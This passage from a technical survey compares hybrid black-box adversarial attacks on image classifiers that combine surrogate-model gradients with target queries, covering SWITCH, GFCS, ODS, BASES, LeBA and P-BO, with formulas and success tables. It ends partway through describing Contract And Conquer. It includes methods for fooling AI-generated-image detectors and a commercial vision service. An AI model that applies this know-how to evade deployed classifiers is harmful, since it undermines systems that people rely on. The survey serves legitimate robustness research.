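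An experiment by Lord and colleagues shows how often neither direction works. Their attack also tries a surrogate gradient in both directions, but it accepts a step only if the target's loss rises. When they removed its fallback to other surrogate-derived directions and used ResNet-152 as the only surrogate, the attack succeeded on 75.9% of images against ResNet-50, 58.6% against VGG-16 and 38.3% against Inception-v3. With the fallback, it succeeded on at least 98.6% against each of them. Nearly all of the additional failures must be images on which neither v nor −v raised the loss at some point. With four surrogates and no fallback, the success rates rose to between 80.2% and 98.7%.

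A step that lowers the loss can help because the surrogate gradient at the new image is usually a little different. In the round trip above, SWITCH returned exactly to its starting point only because v stayed the same. If the cosine between the old and new surrogate gradients were 0.9, the return step would end about 0.045 from the start, almost half a step to the side. From there, the surrogate gradient may point in a direction that works, or the image may just drift until it uses up the perturbation budget.

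Optimisation researchers have studied the same trade-off. Ding, Tran and Vicente (2026), in *Non-monotone direct-search methods for deterministic and stochastic derivative-free optimization*, analyse a search that may accept a worse point, which can help it to move along a narrow curved valley instead of creeping along the bottom. They minimise a function. With the signs changed for an attack, their rule accepts a step along d if

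$$L(x_t + \eta d) \;\ge\; \min(L_1, \dots, L_M) + c\,\eta^2,$$

where L_1, …, L_M are the losses at the current image and the M − 1 distinct images accepted before it, and c is a small positive constant. If no trial step passes, the search stays where it is and shortens the step. After a success, it lengthens the step.

This rule allows a temporary fall in the loss but prevents endless cycling. Each accepted image must exceed the lowest loss among the last M images by a fixed margin, so after M acceptances that lowest loss must have risen. SWITCH, by contrast, accepts any fall in the loss as long as the opposite step would have been worse, and it never shortens the step.

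Ding and colleagues prove that their search needs the same order of iterations as one that requires progress at every step. On standard test problems, their search helped most where the function bent downwards in some direction (negative curvature). The counterpart in an attack is a loss that bends upwards. The proof assumes a smooth function and no perturbation budget, so it doesn't cover an attack on a classifier. Their rule would still be easy to add to SWITCH.

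### Shortening the step instead

The standard response to failure in direct search is to keep the current point and shorten the step. *Revisiting Theoretical Guarantees of Direct-Search Methods* (Dzahini, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2024) surveys the theory behind this. One of its lemmas limits how steep the function can be along a direction that has just failed. For a search that accepts any improvement and has tried both v and −v, the lemma amounts to the earlier condition for a double failure, with an upper limit on the curvature in place of its exact value. The attacker therefore learns little about v from a double failure with a long step. If both directions keep failing as the step shrinks, the slope along v must be close to zero and the attacker should give up on v.

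The two failed queries also indicate how much to shorten the step. Together with the loss at the current image, they determine a parabola. If L₀ is that loss and L₊ and L₋ are the losses after the forward and reverse steps, the peak lies at a distance

$$s = \frac{\eta\,(L_+ - L_-)}{2\,(2L_0 - L_+ - L_-)}$$

along v, or along −v if s is negative. In the example of the round trip, s is 0.033, and trying that point takes one more query. Whenever both steps lower the loss, the peak is less than half a step away, so the available gain is often small.

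The results in the two versions of SWITCH suggest that shorter steps help. Both versions report untargeted attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget and the same surrogates. For TinyImageNet, Ma and colleagues cut the step from 0.01 to 0.003, and the success rate rose from 86.8% to 93.1% on DenseNet-121, and from 75.5% to 85.7% and from 73.0% to 85.4% on the two ResNeXt-101 models. They also added the comparison between the two failed steps, but that can't explain much of the improvement, because when they added it for CIFAR-10 and left the step at 0.01, no success rate changed by more than 1.5 percentage points.

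With shorter steps, the median number of queries on TinyImageNet rose from 20–37 to 73–148, though the medians for shorter steps include failed images and those for longer steps don't. An attacker could avoid the extra queries on easy images by starting with long steps and shortening them only after both directions fail.

Shorter steps don't help when the direction is perpendicular to the true gradient. The classical convergence guarantees surveyed by Dzahini and colleagues require a set of directions in which at least one always points usefully towards improvement, whatever the gradient is. In D dimensions that takes at least D + 1 directions, or 3,073 for a CIFAR image, whereas v and −v lie on a single line. Newer methods need only one or two random directions per iteration, because new draws will sometimes point the right way. A surrogate gradient has no such guarantee, since it can stay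 nearly perpendicular to the true gradient for many steps.

### Reversal in other attacks

Attacks tested both signs of a direction before SWITCH. SimBA, a 2019 attack without a surrogate, moves a fixed distance along one direction at a time, adding or subtracting it according to the target's scores. Lord and colleagues take their test from SimBA, so their use of reversal is better described as parallel to SWITCH than as derived from it. Their attack is also the clearest example after SWITCH of a full step along a surrogate gradient followed by a full step back.

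Like P-RGF, *TIGA* (Du, Bao and colleagues, 2026) learns the sign from small test steps. It steers an image generator so that detectors of AI-generated pictures classify its output as real. It uses gradients from several surrogate detectors to choose which directions to test. It then queries the target a small step each way along each direction and weights the direction by the difference between the two results, so any reversal happens before the attack changes the image.

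## Which other directions can surrogate models supply?

When both v and −v fail, the attacker needs another direction. Besides the loss gradient, a surrogate can supply the gradient of each class score, and the attacker can get more gradients by switching off parts of the network or adding more surrogates. The attacker can compute all of these without querying the target, but needs queries to find out which ones work on it.

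### A random mix of class scores

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, introduced output-diversified sampling (ODS). The attacker draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for each of the C classes, adds up the surrogate's class scores with those weights, and takes the gradient of the sum:

$$d = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c \nabla z_c(x)}{\left\lVert \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c \nabla z_c(x) \right\rVert_2}.$$

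For a photograph of a dog, one random draw might give fox and teapot higher weights than dog and wolf, and the next might give higher weights to other classes. If the highest-scoring wrong class gets a weight of 1, the correct class −1 and all the others 0, the formula gives the gradient of the margin loss, which is therefore a special case of an ODS direction.

Every ODS direction is a combination of C gradients, so they all lie in a subspace with at most C dimensions. For an Inception-v3 surrogate with 1,000 classes, that is at most 1,000 dimensions out of 268,203. Lord and colleagues call this subspace the coimage. To first order, input changes perpendicular to it don't affect any of the surrogate's scores.

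The benefit depends on how much of the target's true gradient lies in the subspace. If the subspace contains a fraction β² of the gradient's squared length and ODS directions spread evenly over it, one direction captures β²/C on average, compared with 1/D for a random direction in the whole input space. ODS is better whenever β² is above C/D, which is only 0.37% at Inception-v3 size. If β² is 5%, an ODS direction captures about 13 times as much as a random one. However, queries within this subspace cannot recover the other 95% unless the image moves and the subspace changes with it.

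The assumption of an even spread is probably pessimistic. A random sum of gradients favours the directions in which the surrogate's scores change fastest, and another network trained on the same photographs may well respond to those directions too. Tashiro and colleagues tested this with VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. The target's outputs after different ODS steps were 0.79 apart on average, compared with 0.07 after steps of random noise. A surrogate with random parameters did not produce this spread, so the effect depends on what the surrogate has learned.

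Using ODS directions in SimBA, which tries one direction at a time in both signs, cut the average number of queries on ResNet-50 from 909 to 242 in untargeted attacks and from 7,114 to 3,503 in targeted ones. Tashiro and colleagues also used them in place of the random directions in RGF. With ResNet-34 as the only surrogate, targeted ℓ2 attacks took 1,043 queries, compared with 2,296 for P-RGF and 3,141 for RGF. (Lord and colleagues later found that most of the untargeted advantage over P-RGF came from different default settings.)

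ODS works even when the surrogate wasn't trained on the target's classes. A surrogate with no score for "dog" has no loss gradient for a picture of a dog, but the attacker can still get a direction by combining the scores it does have. Tashiro and colleagues trained five small networks on 100 ImageNet classes that did not appear in the attack, then used them in an untargeted label-only attack that gradually shrinks the perturbation. After 10,000 queries, the median ℓ2 perturbation was 0.98, compared with 4.30 for random noise and 0.57 for surrogates trained on the full dataset.

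### Loss gradients first

Lord and colleagues' attack, "Gradient First, Coimage Second" (GFCS), uses ODS only as a fallback. At each image, it proceeds as follows.

1. Pick a surrogate that it hasn't yet tried at this image and compute its loss gradient, scaled to unit length.
2. Query the target after a step of length 2.0 along the gradient. If the loss doesn't rise, query it after the same step in the opposite direction.
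3. If both steps fail, move on to the next surrogate.
4. Once every surrogate has failed, draw ODS directions from randomly chosen surrogates and test each in both signs until one raises the loss.
5. After any success, move to the new image, mark all surrogates as untried and go back to loss gradients.

GFCS also removes one source of disagreement between the models by using the target's scores to choose which wrong class the margin loss uses, even when it computes the gradient on a surrogate. If the target gives fox its second-highest score, the surrogate gradient pushes the image towards fox, whichever class the surrogate ranks second.

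The table gives results for untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images per target model, with a limit of 10,000 queries. The single surrogate is ResNet-152. The set of four contains VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNet-v2.

| Target | GFCS, one surrogate | Loss gradients only, one surrogate | GFCS, four surrogates | Loss gradients only, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 99.90%, median 6 queries | 58.55% | 100% | 98.65% |
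| ResNet-50 | 99.85%, median 4 queries | 75.90% | 99.95% | 96.50% |
| Inception-v3 | 98.60%, median 18 queries | 38.25% | 99.40% | 80.20% |

Removing the fallback doesn't change the median query counts, 6 for VGG-16 and 4 for ResNet-50, because more than half of the images never need it. The medians therefore reflect how few queries loss gradients need on the images where they succeed. The success rates near 100% depend on the fallback.

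ODS directions also work well on their own. SimBA with ODS, using the same step length and only ResNet-152 as a surrogate, had median query counts of 15, 11 and 36 on the three targets. Its success rates were within about a quarter of a percentage point of those of GFCS. Trying the loss gradient first, as GFCS does, reduces the median query count by between half and two thirds.

The attacker needs to recompute the directions as the image changes. Lord and colleagues tested a fixed list instead, which they made by collecting surrogate gradients over a sample of images and extracting the most common directions. This list did no better than a standard list of low-frequency wave patterns, which requires no surrogate, and GFCS was far more efficient than either.

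### What the fallback rescues

Reversal can't account for the images that the fallback rescues, because the attack tests both signs with or without it. It might seem odd that such a useful gradient leaves 41% of VGG-16 images unsolved, but without the fallback, a single failure in both signs ends the attack. Suppose that each step has a 10% chance of such a dead end. An attack that needs five steps would then finish only 59% of the time, even though the surrogate is useful at nine steps out of ten. (The 10% and the five steps are made up.)

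If four surrogates failed independently at that rate, they would almost never all fail on the same image. They rarely did on VGG-16, but a fifth of the images remained unsolved on Inception-v3, which suggests that different surrogates' loss gradients tend to fail on the same images. ODS helps there because it can draw new directions from the same surrogates without changing the image.

GFCS never shortens its step, so the experiment doesn't show that the failed loss gradients were useless. A step of 2.0 is about a sixth of the perturbation budget for VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and a shorter step along v might have raised the loss. But the fallback uses the same step length, so each time it succeeds, it has found another direction that raises the loss at a distance where v and −v did not.

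### How often does transfer fail?

Lord and colleagues argue that researchers generally overestimate how often surrogate gradients fail to transfer. But Ma and colleagues write that the surrogate gradient often points the wrong way in targeted attacks or when the surrogate and target architectures differ greatly. Their attack, SWITCH, reversed the gradient in about half to more than four fifths of its iterations.

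The two findings are less contradictory than they look because they count different things and define success differently. SWITCH's rates are calculated over iterations, and a single stalled image can contribute thousands of them. Lord and colleagues count images, and the attack succeeds on most of these within about ten queries. When a forward step fails and the reverse step raises the loss, this counts as a reversal in SWITCH but as a successful use of the surrogate gradient in GFCS.

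The budgets also differ. The rule Lord and colleagues use allows an ℓ2 change of about 1.75 for CIFAR images, compared with 1.0 in SWITCH. A larger budget leaves more room for steps that are only roughly right. When Lord and colleagues cut the ImageNet budget by more than half, to 5.0, GFCS still needed the fewest queries on easy images, but with one surrogate its final success rate fell slightly below those of some competitors.

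Counted by image, Lord and colleagues' claim holds for untargeted attacks between similar networks, where one surrogate often suffices and several nearly always do. Their results don't support extending it to targeted attacks, where more than half of the 1,000 images needed the fallback at least once, even with four surrogates. Most untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 also needed the fallback when they used a single surrogate. On images that need both kinds of direction, the ODS part typically takes about ten times as many queries as the loss gradients.

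The GFCS paper also criticises SWITCH-RGF for falling back on random directions in the full input space, and attributes the large gap between the two attacks' results to this choice. The argument about dimension is sound, but the paper's main comparison leaves out SWITCH, and the two attacks' published results come from different datasets, targets and budgets. Running GFCS with an RGF fallback would directly test whether the choice of fallback explains the gap.

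### Many gradients from one network

An attacker with only a few surrogates can get more directions by altering them. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) does this with dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units in a network. A network can usually still classify images with some units missing, so its gradient is likely to remain meaningful. Each random choice of units gives a new gradient.

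Their attack keeps a running estimate of the true gradient and updates it with two queries per iteration. It picks a surrogate at random, computes its loss gradient u with dropout, and forms two directions by tilting the estimate slightly towards u and slightly away from it. It then queries the target a short distance along each direction. If the loss is higher along the one tilted towards u, the attack adds some of u to the estimate, and otherwise it subtracts some. It then moves the image by a sign step along the updated estimate. The dropout rate starts at 5% and rises by one percentage point per iteration to a maximum of 50%, so images that take more iterations to attack get more varied directions.

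The next table shows how dropout affects the failure rate and the average number of queries per successful attack. The attacks are untargeted, against a WRN-28 for CIFAR-10, and use an AlexNet and four VGG networks as surrogates.

| Images used to train the surrogates | No dropout | Dropout up to 20% | Dropout up to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 9.6%, 519 | 0.9%, 380 | 0.3%, 392 |
| 10,000 | 3.2%, 239 | 0.7%, 174 | 0.3%, 212 |
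| 50,000 (the target's own training set) | 1.4%, 59 | 0.2%, 77 | 0.2%, 111 |

Dropout helps most when the surrogates are poor. The averages leave out failures, which is why dropout seems to slow the attack down in the last row. If each failure counts as the full 10,000 queries, that row's average is about 198 without dropout and 97 with dropout up to 20%.

A single surrogate with dropout can work almost as well as a collection of models. With the surrogates trained on 2,000 images and dropout up to 50%, the attack using only VGG-19 failed on 0.6% of images and averaged 400 queries, compared with 0.3% and 392 queries using all five networks. Adding random vectors to the set of directions helped little, so the new directions apparently need to reflect what a trained network has learned.

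On Inception-v3, with three small ResNets as surrogates, the attack failed on 1.1% of images and averaged 462 queries. The strongest earlier method in the comparison, which uses the same kind of running estimate but no surrogate, failed on 4.2% and averaged 887 queries. The surrogates shared no training images with the target, so this test is more realistic than most.

### Reweighting an ensemble

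GFCS and the subspace attack use one surrogate per step. BASES, introduced in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2022), attacks up to 20 surrogates at once and uses the target's outputs to adjust each surrogate's weight.

Each surrogate i has a weight w_i, and the weights sum to one. The inner part of the method runs ten sign-gradient steps on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses,

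$$L_{\text{ens}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i L_i(x),$$

which produces a finished adversarial image without any queries. The outer part sends that image to the target. If the attack fails, BASES picks one surrogate, raises its weight slightly in one copy and lowers it in another, builds an image from each set of weights, and queries both. It keeps whichever gives the higher attack loss, then moves on to the next surrogate. The search over weights has only 20 dimensions.

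Cai and colleagues compared BASES with GFCS, using the same 20 surrogates, and with TREMBA, which trains an image generator on surrogates and then uses queries to search over the generator's internal code. The table gives the average number of queries and the success rate for targeted ImageNet attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 brightness levels. BASES could make up to 50 queries per image, and the other two methods could make up to 500.

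| Attack | Search dimensions | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNeXt-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 1,568 | 92, 89.2% | 70, 90.5% | 100, 85.1% |
| GFCS | 1,000 | 101, 89.1% | 76, 95.2% | 86, 92.9% |
| BASES | 20 | 3.0, 95.9% | 1.8, 99.4% | 1.8, 99.7% |

BASES needs so few queries partly because it does far more computation before each one. GFCS queries the target after every step, while BASES first takes ten steps, each using all 20 surrogates. Building one image took about 18 seconds on the graphics card that Cai and colleagues used. The surrogates were also closely related to the targets. They included two other VGG networks, two other DenseNets and a larger ResNeXt, all from the same public library and trained on ImageNet.

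The first query in BASES, made before any weights change, uses equal weights and is therefore an ordinary transfer attack on an ensemble. It fooled DenseNet-121 on 75.5% of images. To test whether another kind of search could succeed on the rest, Cai and colleagues continued from the failed images with Square Attack, a strong random search that uses no surrogate. Within 500 queries, it succeeded on only about a third of them, which raised the total to 83.8%, compared with 99.4% for BASES.

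It is less clear that the new weights explain why the attack eventually succeeds on the remaining images. Judging by the published averages, the DenseNet-121 images that failed on the first query needed about four queries in total, or roughly two weight updates. Each update changes one surrogate's weight by a tenth of its starting value, for example from 0.050 to 0.055, which is a small change to make a failed targeted attack succeed.

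The extra optimisation may matter more. In the published algorithm, each round appears to continue from the perturbation kept in the previous round, so every weight update also adds ten gradient steps. Targeted transfer attacks usually need many more than ten. Other results fit this explanation. Success barely changed when the size of the weight updates varied twentyfold, and computing the best weight changes from the target's own gradients worked about as well as trying one surrogate at a time.

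Cai and colleagues also took a sequence of images that BASES built while attacking VGG-19 and tried them in order on six other networks. The outputs of these networks did not affect the weights, yet the sequence eventually fooled five of them on almost every image. On the sixth, a large vision transformer, the success rate rose from 18% with the first image to 63%. An experiment that kept the weights equal and added ten steps before each query would show how much the reweighting contributes.

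Attack success depends on ensemble size. With 20 surrogates, success on VGG-19 rose from 54% at the first query to 96% within 50 queries. Ten surrogates were enough to reach 98% on DenseNet-121, but four did noticeably worse on all three targets. Against Google Cloud Vision, whose models and training data Cai and colleagues did not know, untargeted attacks succeeded on 91 of 100 images with an average of 2.9 queries. Any change in the service's top label counted as a success, even a change to a near-synonym.

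### Mixtures, learned spaces and better starting points

*ARMOR* (2026) also searches over a few weights, but it applies them to three finished perturbations instead of to the surrogates' losses, so it doesn't need to run a new attack on the surrogates for every set of weights. It sums the weighted perturbations, clips the result to the budget, and adjusts the weights by random hill climbing. The search tries to increase a score that combines the target's probability for the chosen class with the surrogates' average probability for that class, minus a penalty for visible damage to the image. Including the surrogates may help the result transfer to other models, but it can also lead the search to choose a mixture with a lower probability on the target, which is a drawback if the attacker cares about only one target.

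Other methods learn a search space in advance, including CGAttack and DifAttack, which both appear in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*. CGAttack learns a probability distribution over adversarial perturbations. When it moves to a new target, it keeps some of its parameters fixed and updates the rest with queries. DifAttack trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate an image's visible content from its adversarial part, then searches only over the adversarial part. Like TREMBA, both methods need this prior training, whereas ODS and GFCS use pretrained classifiers as they are.

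A surrogate can also supply only the starting point. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) builds a perturbation on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and uses it to start a label-only attack that flips the signs of a few pixel changes at a time. On ResNet-50, the average number of queries fell from 10,522 to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so nearly all of the remaining queries must have gone to a minority of images that the CLIP perturbation helped much less.

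## Can queries correct the surrogate model itself?

Most hybrid attacks use the target's outputs to decide how to use the surrogate's directions, such as whether to keep, reverse or reweight them. The surrogate stays the same, so it can repeat a mistake at the next step and on the next image. But the attacker can also train the surrogate on these outputs, since each one shows how the target responds to a particular change in the input. Early substitute training did this before the attack, starting from an untrained network. Most of the methods below start with a trained model and correct it during the attack.

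### Matching the target's slopes

*Learning Black-Box Attackers with Transferable Priors and Query Feedback* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) introduced LeBA, which retrains its surrogate during the attack. LeBA builds on SimBA++, the paper's version with a fixed surrogate. Once every 20 iterations, SimBA++ runs a ten-step transfer attack on the surrogate, queries the target once and keeps the result if it helps. In the other iterations, it picks a pixel at random, with higher odds where the surrogate gradient is large, blurs the change over neighbouring pixels, and tries adding it and then subtracting it. In these iterations, the surrogate only influences where the image is changed, and the queries determine the sign of the change.

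LeBA stores the small steps, including the failed ones. For a step Δ = x′ − x, the target's loss changes by about gᵀΔ, and the attacker already knows this change from the queries. The surrogate gradient g_s predicts a change of g_sᵀΔ. After every 24 stored steps, LeBA trains the surrogate to bring the two closer by reducing the backward loss,

$$\ell_B = \operatorname{mean}\left[\,g_s^{\top}\Delta - \gamma\,\bigl(L(x') - L(x)\bigr)\right]^2,$$

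where L is the cross-entropy loss. The factor γ allows for a surrogate whose loss is steeper or flatter overall than the target's, since that doesn't affect the direction of its gradient. LeBA estimates γ from the same steps:

$$\gamma \approx \frac{\sum \lvert g_s^{\top}\Delta\rvert}{\sum \lvert L(x') - L(x)\rvert}.$$

It keeps a running average of this ratio, starting at 3. The absolute values keep γ positive, so rescaling never changes a sign, and a wrong sign still counts as an error. If γ is 3 and a step raises the target's loss by 0.01, the surrogate should predict 0.03. A prediction of 0.06 adds 0.0009 to the squared error, while a prediction of −0.06 adds 0.0081, nine times as much.

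LeBA also uses a forward loss, the squared difference between the probabilities that the two models give to the correct class. It multiplies this by 0.01 and adds it to the backward loss.

The backward loss takes more computation than an ordinary training loss. Training adjusts a network's parameters θ according to how the loss depends on them, but g_s is already a derivative with respect to the input. The attacker therefore needs

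$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\Delta^{\top}\nabla_x L_s(x;\theta)\right),$$

where L_s is the surrogate's loss. Standard software computes the input gradient, keeps a record of that calculation, and then differentiates the calculation itself with respect to θ. None of this takes any queries.

If the surrogate is linear, with L_s(x) = θᵀx, its gradient is θ, and training on a step Δ changes θ only along Δ. The slopes in all perpendicular directions stay the same, so 24 steps would correct at most 24 independent directions out of 268,203 for an Inception-v3 image. A deep network uses the same parameters in many places, so retraining on one step also changes its gradient elsewhere in the image and on other images. These wider changes may improve the gradient, but the loss doesn't ensure that they do.

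### What retraining adds

Yang and colleagues ran untargeted ℓ2 attacks with a ResNet-152 surrogate and at most 10,000 queries per image. They retrained the surrogate while attacking 1,000 ImageNet images, then froze it and attacked 1,000 new ones. The table gives average queries per image, counting each failed attack as 10,000.

| Target | First images, fixed surrogate | First images, LeBA | New images, original surrogate | New images, retrained surrogate |
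|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 373 | 302 | 213 | 171 |
| ResNet-50 | 197 | 189 | 110 | 97 |
| VGG-16 | 176 | 155 | 99 | 96 |
| Inception-v4 | 583 | 473 | 362 | 324 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 952 | 837 | 558 | 524 |

Retraining reduced queries on the first set by 4% to 19% and raised success rates by less than one percentage point. The reduction on Inception-v3 is clearly more than chance, because three runs of LeBA averaged 301 to 304 queries, compared with 365 to 379 for three runs of SimBA++. On ResNet-50, the two methods' ranges overlap.

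Using a fixed surrogate saves many more queries than retraining it does. The search took 892 queries on Inception-v3 without the periodic transfer attacks. Adding them cut this to 373, and retraining the surrogate cut it further to 302.

On Inception-v3, training the surrogate only to copy the target's probabilities (the forward loss) reduced the average to 335. This is more than half of the full improvement, and it doesn't require differentiating through a gradient. The backward loss alone reduced the average to 316. Leaving the surrogate unchanged and training a second network to correct its gradient barely helped (364).

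Yang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't sensitive to the choice of surrogate, but their results with VGG-16 as the surrogate for Inception-v3 are weaker. Retraining cut the average number of queries from 462 to 425, entirely because the attack succeeded on a few more images. On successful attacks alone, the average was 337 without retraining and 338 with it.

The corrections carried over to new images, where the retrained surrogate saved 2% to 20% of queries. By then it had learned from attacks that used about 300,000 queries on Inception-v3, though the attacker would have needed most of those for the attacks anyway. Within the first set, LeBA keeps its surrogate from one image to the next, so the saving there reflects both what the surrogate learns from the current image and what it learned from earlier ones. Resetting the surrogate before each image would separate the two effects.

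### Retraining on labels between images

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) consider an attacker who wants adversarial examples for many images. For each image, their attack builds an adversarial example on a group of surrogates and tries it on the target. If the example fails, a query-based attack starts from it. The attack then retrains the surrogates on the inputs and the target's outputs from this search before moving to the next image, so the retraining needs no extra queries.

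"Hybrid Batch Attacks" tested three ways surrogates and queries might help each other, and found only one generally useful: starting the query search from an adversarial example made on the surrogates. Retraining the surrogates on query results made a significant difference against an adversarially trained digit classifier, where it made ordinary surrogates more robust. The paper found no support for guiding the search with surrogate gradients, because their cosines with the target's gradients were close to zero on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. It left the question open, and the earlier calculations showed that in so many dimensions even a small cosine can be worth dozens of queries.

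The starting point alone saved many queries when the surrogates transferred well. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, 63.6% of the examples worked on the first query. Continuing the others with AutoZOOM, a query-based attack, reduced the queries per adversarial example from 1,203 to 276. Even on images where the first query failed, the number fell from 2,143 to 781. On ImageNet, only 3.4% worked on the first query, and with the query-based attack of Ilyas and colleagues the number fell from 18,797 to 14,430.

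Retraining carried over in LeBA but wasn't generally useful here. One possible reason is that a search makes thousands of queries around one image and gets the same label for most of them, so the labels add little information after the first few. LeBA learns from the change in the target's loss at every step, even when the label stays the same. The two studies also differ in their attacks and surrogates, so this explanation needs a direct test.

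### A surrogate trained to adapt

A surrogate can also be trained in advance to adapt quickly to any target. *Simulating Unknown Target Models for Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (Ma, Chen and Yong, 2020) does this with meta-learning, which trains a model to learn well from a few examples. Its surrogate, the Simulator, is trained on sequences of queries that an attack called Bandits made against many other networks. For each sequence, a copy of the Simulator trains on the first t pairs of queries and then predicts the network's outputs on the later pairs. The copy's errors on the later pairs determine how to change the Simulator's starting parameters.

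During a real attack, the attacker sends both queries to the target in each of the first t iterations. After that, it queries the target only in every m-th iteration, when it also retrains the Simulator on the latest t pairs. All the other queries go to the Simulator. With t = 10 and m = 5 (values chosen for illustration), 100 iterations take 56 queries to the target instead of 200.

For the same number of iterations, this arrangement can reduce queries by at most a factor of m. Ma, Chen and Yong claim a reduction of "several orders of magnitude" compared with the baseline, which would require a very large m or far fewer iterations.

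The Simulator learns to match the target's class scores on each query separately, but the attack uses the difference between the two losses in a pair. An error that affects both losses equally cancels out, while a small error in only one can reverse the estimated slope. LeBA's backward loss trains the surrogate on this difference directly, so it may suit the attack better. The Simulator has the advantage of needing no queries to the target during preparation, and the same starting parameters work for many targets.

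### Correcting the loss without changing the network

*Efficient Black-box Adversarial Attacks via Bayesian Optimization Guided by a Function Prior* (Cheng, Miao and colleagues, 2024) keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed and learns a correction to its loss. Its method, Prior-guided Bayesian Optimization (P-BO), models the target's loss with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The process's mean function is the best guess of the loss before any queries, and its kernel k(x, x′) sets how strongly the errors of that guess at two points are related. P-BO uses the surrogate's loss L_s as the mean function, where ordinary Bayesian optimisation usually uses zero.

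After T queries, the prediction for any image x is

$$\mu_T(x) = L_s(x) + \mathbf{k}_T(x)^{\top}\mathbf{K}_T^{-1}\left(\mathbf{y}_T - \mathbf{y}'_T\right).$$

Here **y**_T contains the target's losses at the queried images, and **y**′_T contains the surrogate's losses at the same images. The matrix **K**_T contains the kernel values between pairs of queried images, and **k**_T(x) contains the kernel values between x and each queried image.

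After a single query, P-BO corrects the surrogate's loss at other images by adding its error at the queried image, scaled down with distance. Suppose the surrogate gives a loss of 0.1 at the queried image and the target gives −0.3, so the error is −0.4. At a nearby image where the kernel has 90% of its maximum value, P-BO lowers its prediction by 0.36. At a distant image where the kernel has 20% of its maximum, it lowers the prediction by 0.08.

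P-BO chooses its next query by searching within the perturbation budget for the image that maximises μ_T(x) + βσ_T(x). The second term favours images whose predicted value is still uncertain, as measured by the standard deviation σ_T, and β is set to 3. The search takes 50 gradient steps on the attacker's hardware. The gradient of μ_T is the surrogate gradient plus the gradient of the correction, so the queries change the direction of the search.

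### The regret bound

Regret measures how far each query falls short of the highest loss available, L(x\*). Cheng, Miao and colleagues prove that the total regret over T queries satisfies

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[L(x^*) - L(x_t)\right] \;\le\; \lVert L - L_s\rVert_k\,\sqrt{\frac{8\,T\,I_T}{\log(1+\sigma^{-2})}}.$$

The norm ‖·‖_k is larger for functions that are bigger or less smooth, as measured by the kernel. I_T is the most information that T queries could provide about the function, and σ² is the noise level assumed in the model, although the target's answers have no noise. Without a surrogate, ‖L‖_k replaces ‖L − L_s‖_k, so the surrogate improves the bound only if L − L_s is smaller or smoother than the target's loss L.

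This condition is hard to meet. If both losses are linear and their gradients have the same length, the alignment must be at least 0.5. The best surrogate in the SWITCH experiments averaged 0.235, and at that value, using L_s in full makes the bound about 24% larger.

P-BO therefore replaces L_s with λL_s and adjusts λ during the attack. It sets λ to the value that makes the observed losses most probable, which is in effect the multiple of the surrogate's losses that best fits the target's. In the linear example, the best λ equals the alignment α, and the bound becomes √(1 − α²) times its size without a surrogate. A surrogate with zero alignment then leaves the bound unchanged, and one with an alignment of 0.235 reduces it by only 3%.

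The guarantee also assumes that β equals ‖L − L_s‖_k, which the attacker doesn't know, and that both losses are smooth enough for the kernel. In thousands of dimensions, even 1,000 queried images can be so far apart that their losses are only weakly related. I_T then grows almost in proportion to T, and the bound on the average regret barely falls. The bound is more useful for explaining how a bad surrogate can hurt an attack than for predicting how many queries the attack needs.

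### P-BO with good and bad surrogates

On CIFAR-10, P-BO did far better than the linear example suggests. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ResNet-50 with a wide residual network as the surrogate, it succeeded on every test image with an average of 15 queries. Bayesian optimisation without a surrogate succeeded on 99.6% and averaged 83 queries, and P-RGF succeeded on 98.4% and averaged 55. This may be because two networks' losses agree better over long distances than their gradients do at a single point, as in the earlier example of a rippled surface.

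The median was 11 queries, and P-BO always begins with ten random ones, so most images needed at most one query that the method chose. That query is close to a transfer attack, since the model has learned little by then. An alternative that centred its search on a finished transfer example had nearly the same median (12) but averaged 78 queries, so the corrected loss mattered mainly on the harder images.

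On ImageNet, a surrogate used at full weight can harm the attack. The next table gives success rates within 1,000 queries and the average number of queries per successful attack, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| Method | Inception-v3 | MobileNet-v2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate | 89.2%, 169 | 97.8%, 133 | 77.5%, 219 |
| P-BO, λ = 1 | 60.8%, 186 | 78.7%, 136 | 43.9%, 223 |
| P-BO, adaptive λ | 91.4%, 115 | 98.7%, 95 | 83.6%, 189 |

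At full weight, the surrogate lowered the success rate on Inception-v3 by 28 percentage points, even though each query corrected the model. This is probably because each correction fades with distance. After failing in one place, the attack can move to another where the surrogate's loss is high and equally wrong, and there are far more such places than queries. The adaptive weight reduces the surrogate's influence everywhere at once. By the fifth iteration, the weight had fallen to about 0.4 on ImageNet, compared with about 0.8 on CIFAR-10. When Cheng, Miao and colleagues repeated the ImageNet attacks in a smaller search space with four different surrogates, full weight lowered success on every target and the adaptive weight raised it.

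They also tried a deliberately poor match on CIFAR-10, using an adversarially trained surrogate to attack ordinary targets. Against ResNet-50, P-BO averaged 84 queries with the surrogate at full weight and 66 with the adaptive weight. The attack without a surrogate averaged 83, so the adaptive weight made even this surrogate slightly useful, but a good surrogate brought the average down to 15.

### What *Contract And Conquer* guarantees

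*Contract And Conquer* trains a new surrogate for each image and claims to prove that the attack will succeed. The attack works with scores or with labels alone.

1. Out of 10,000 images from a separate dataset, take the 299 closest to x, the image under attack. Query the target for its answers on these and on x.
2. Train a small network, the surrogate, to reproduce the answers.
3. Attack the surrogate with a few sign-gradient steps to get an adversarial example z_j, and query the target with it.
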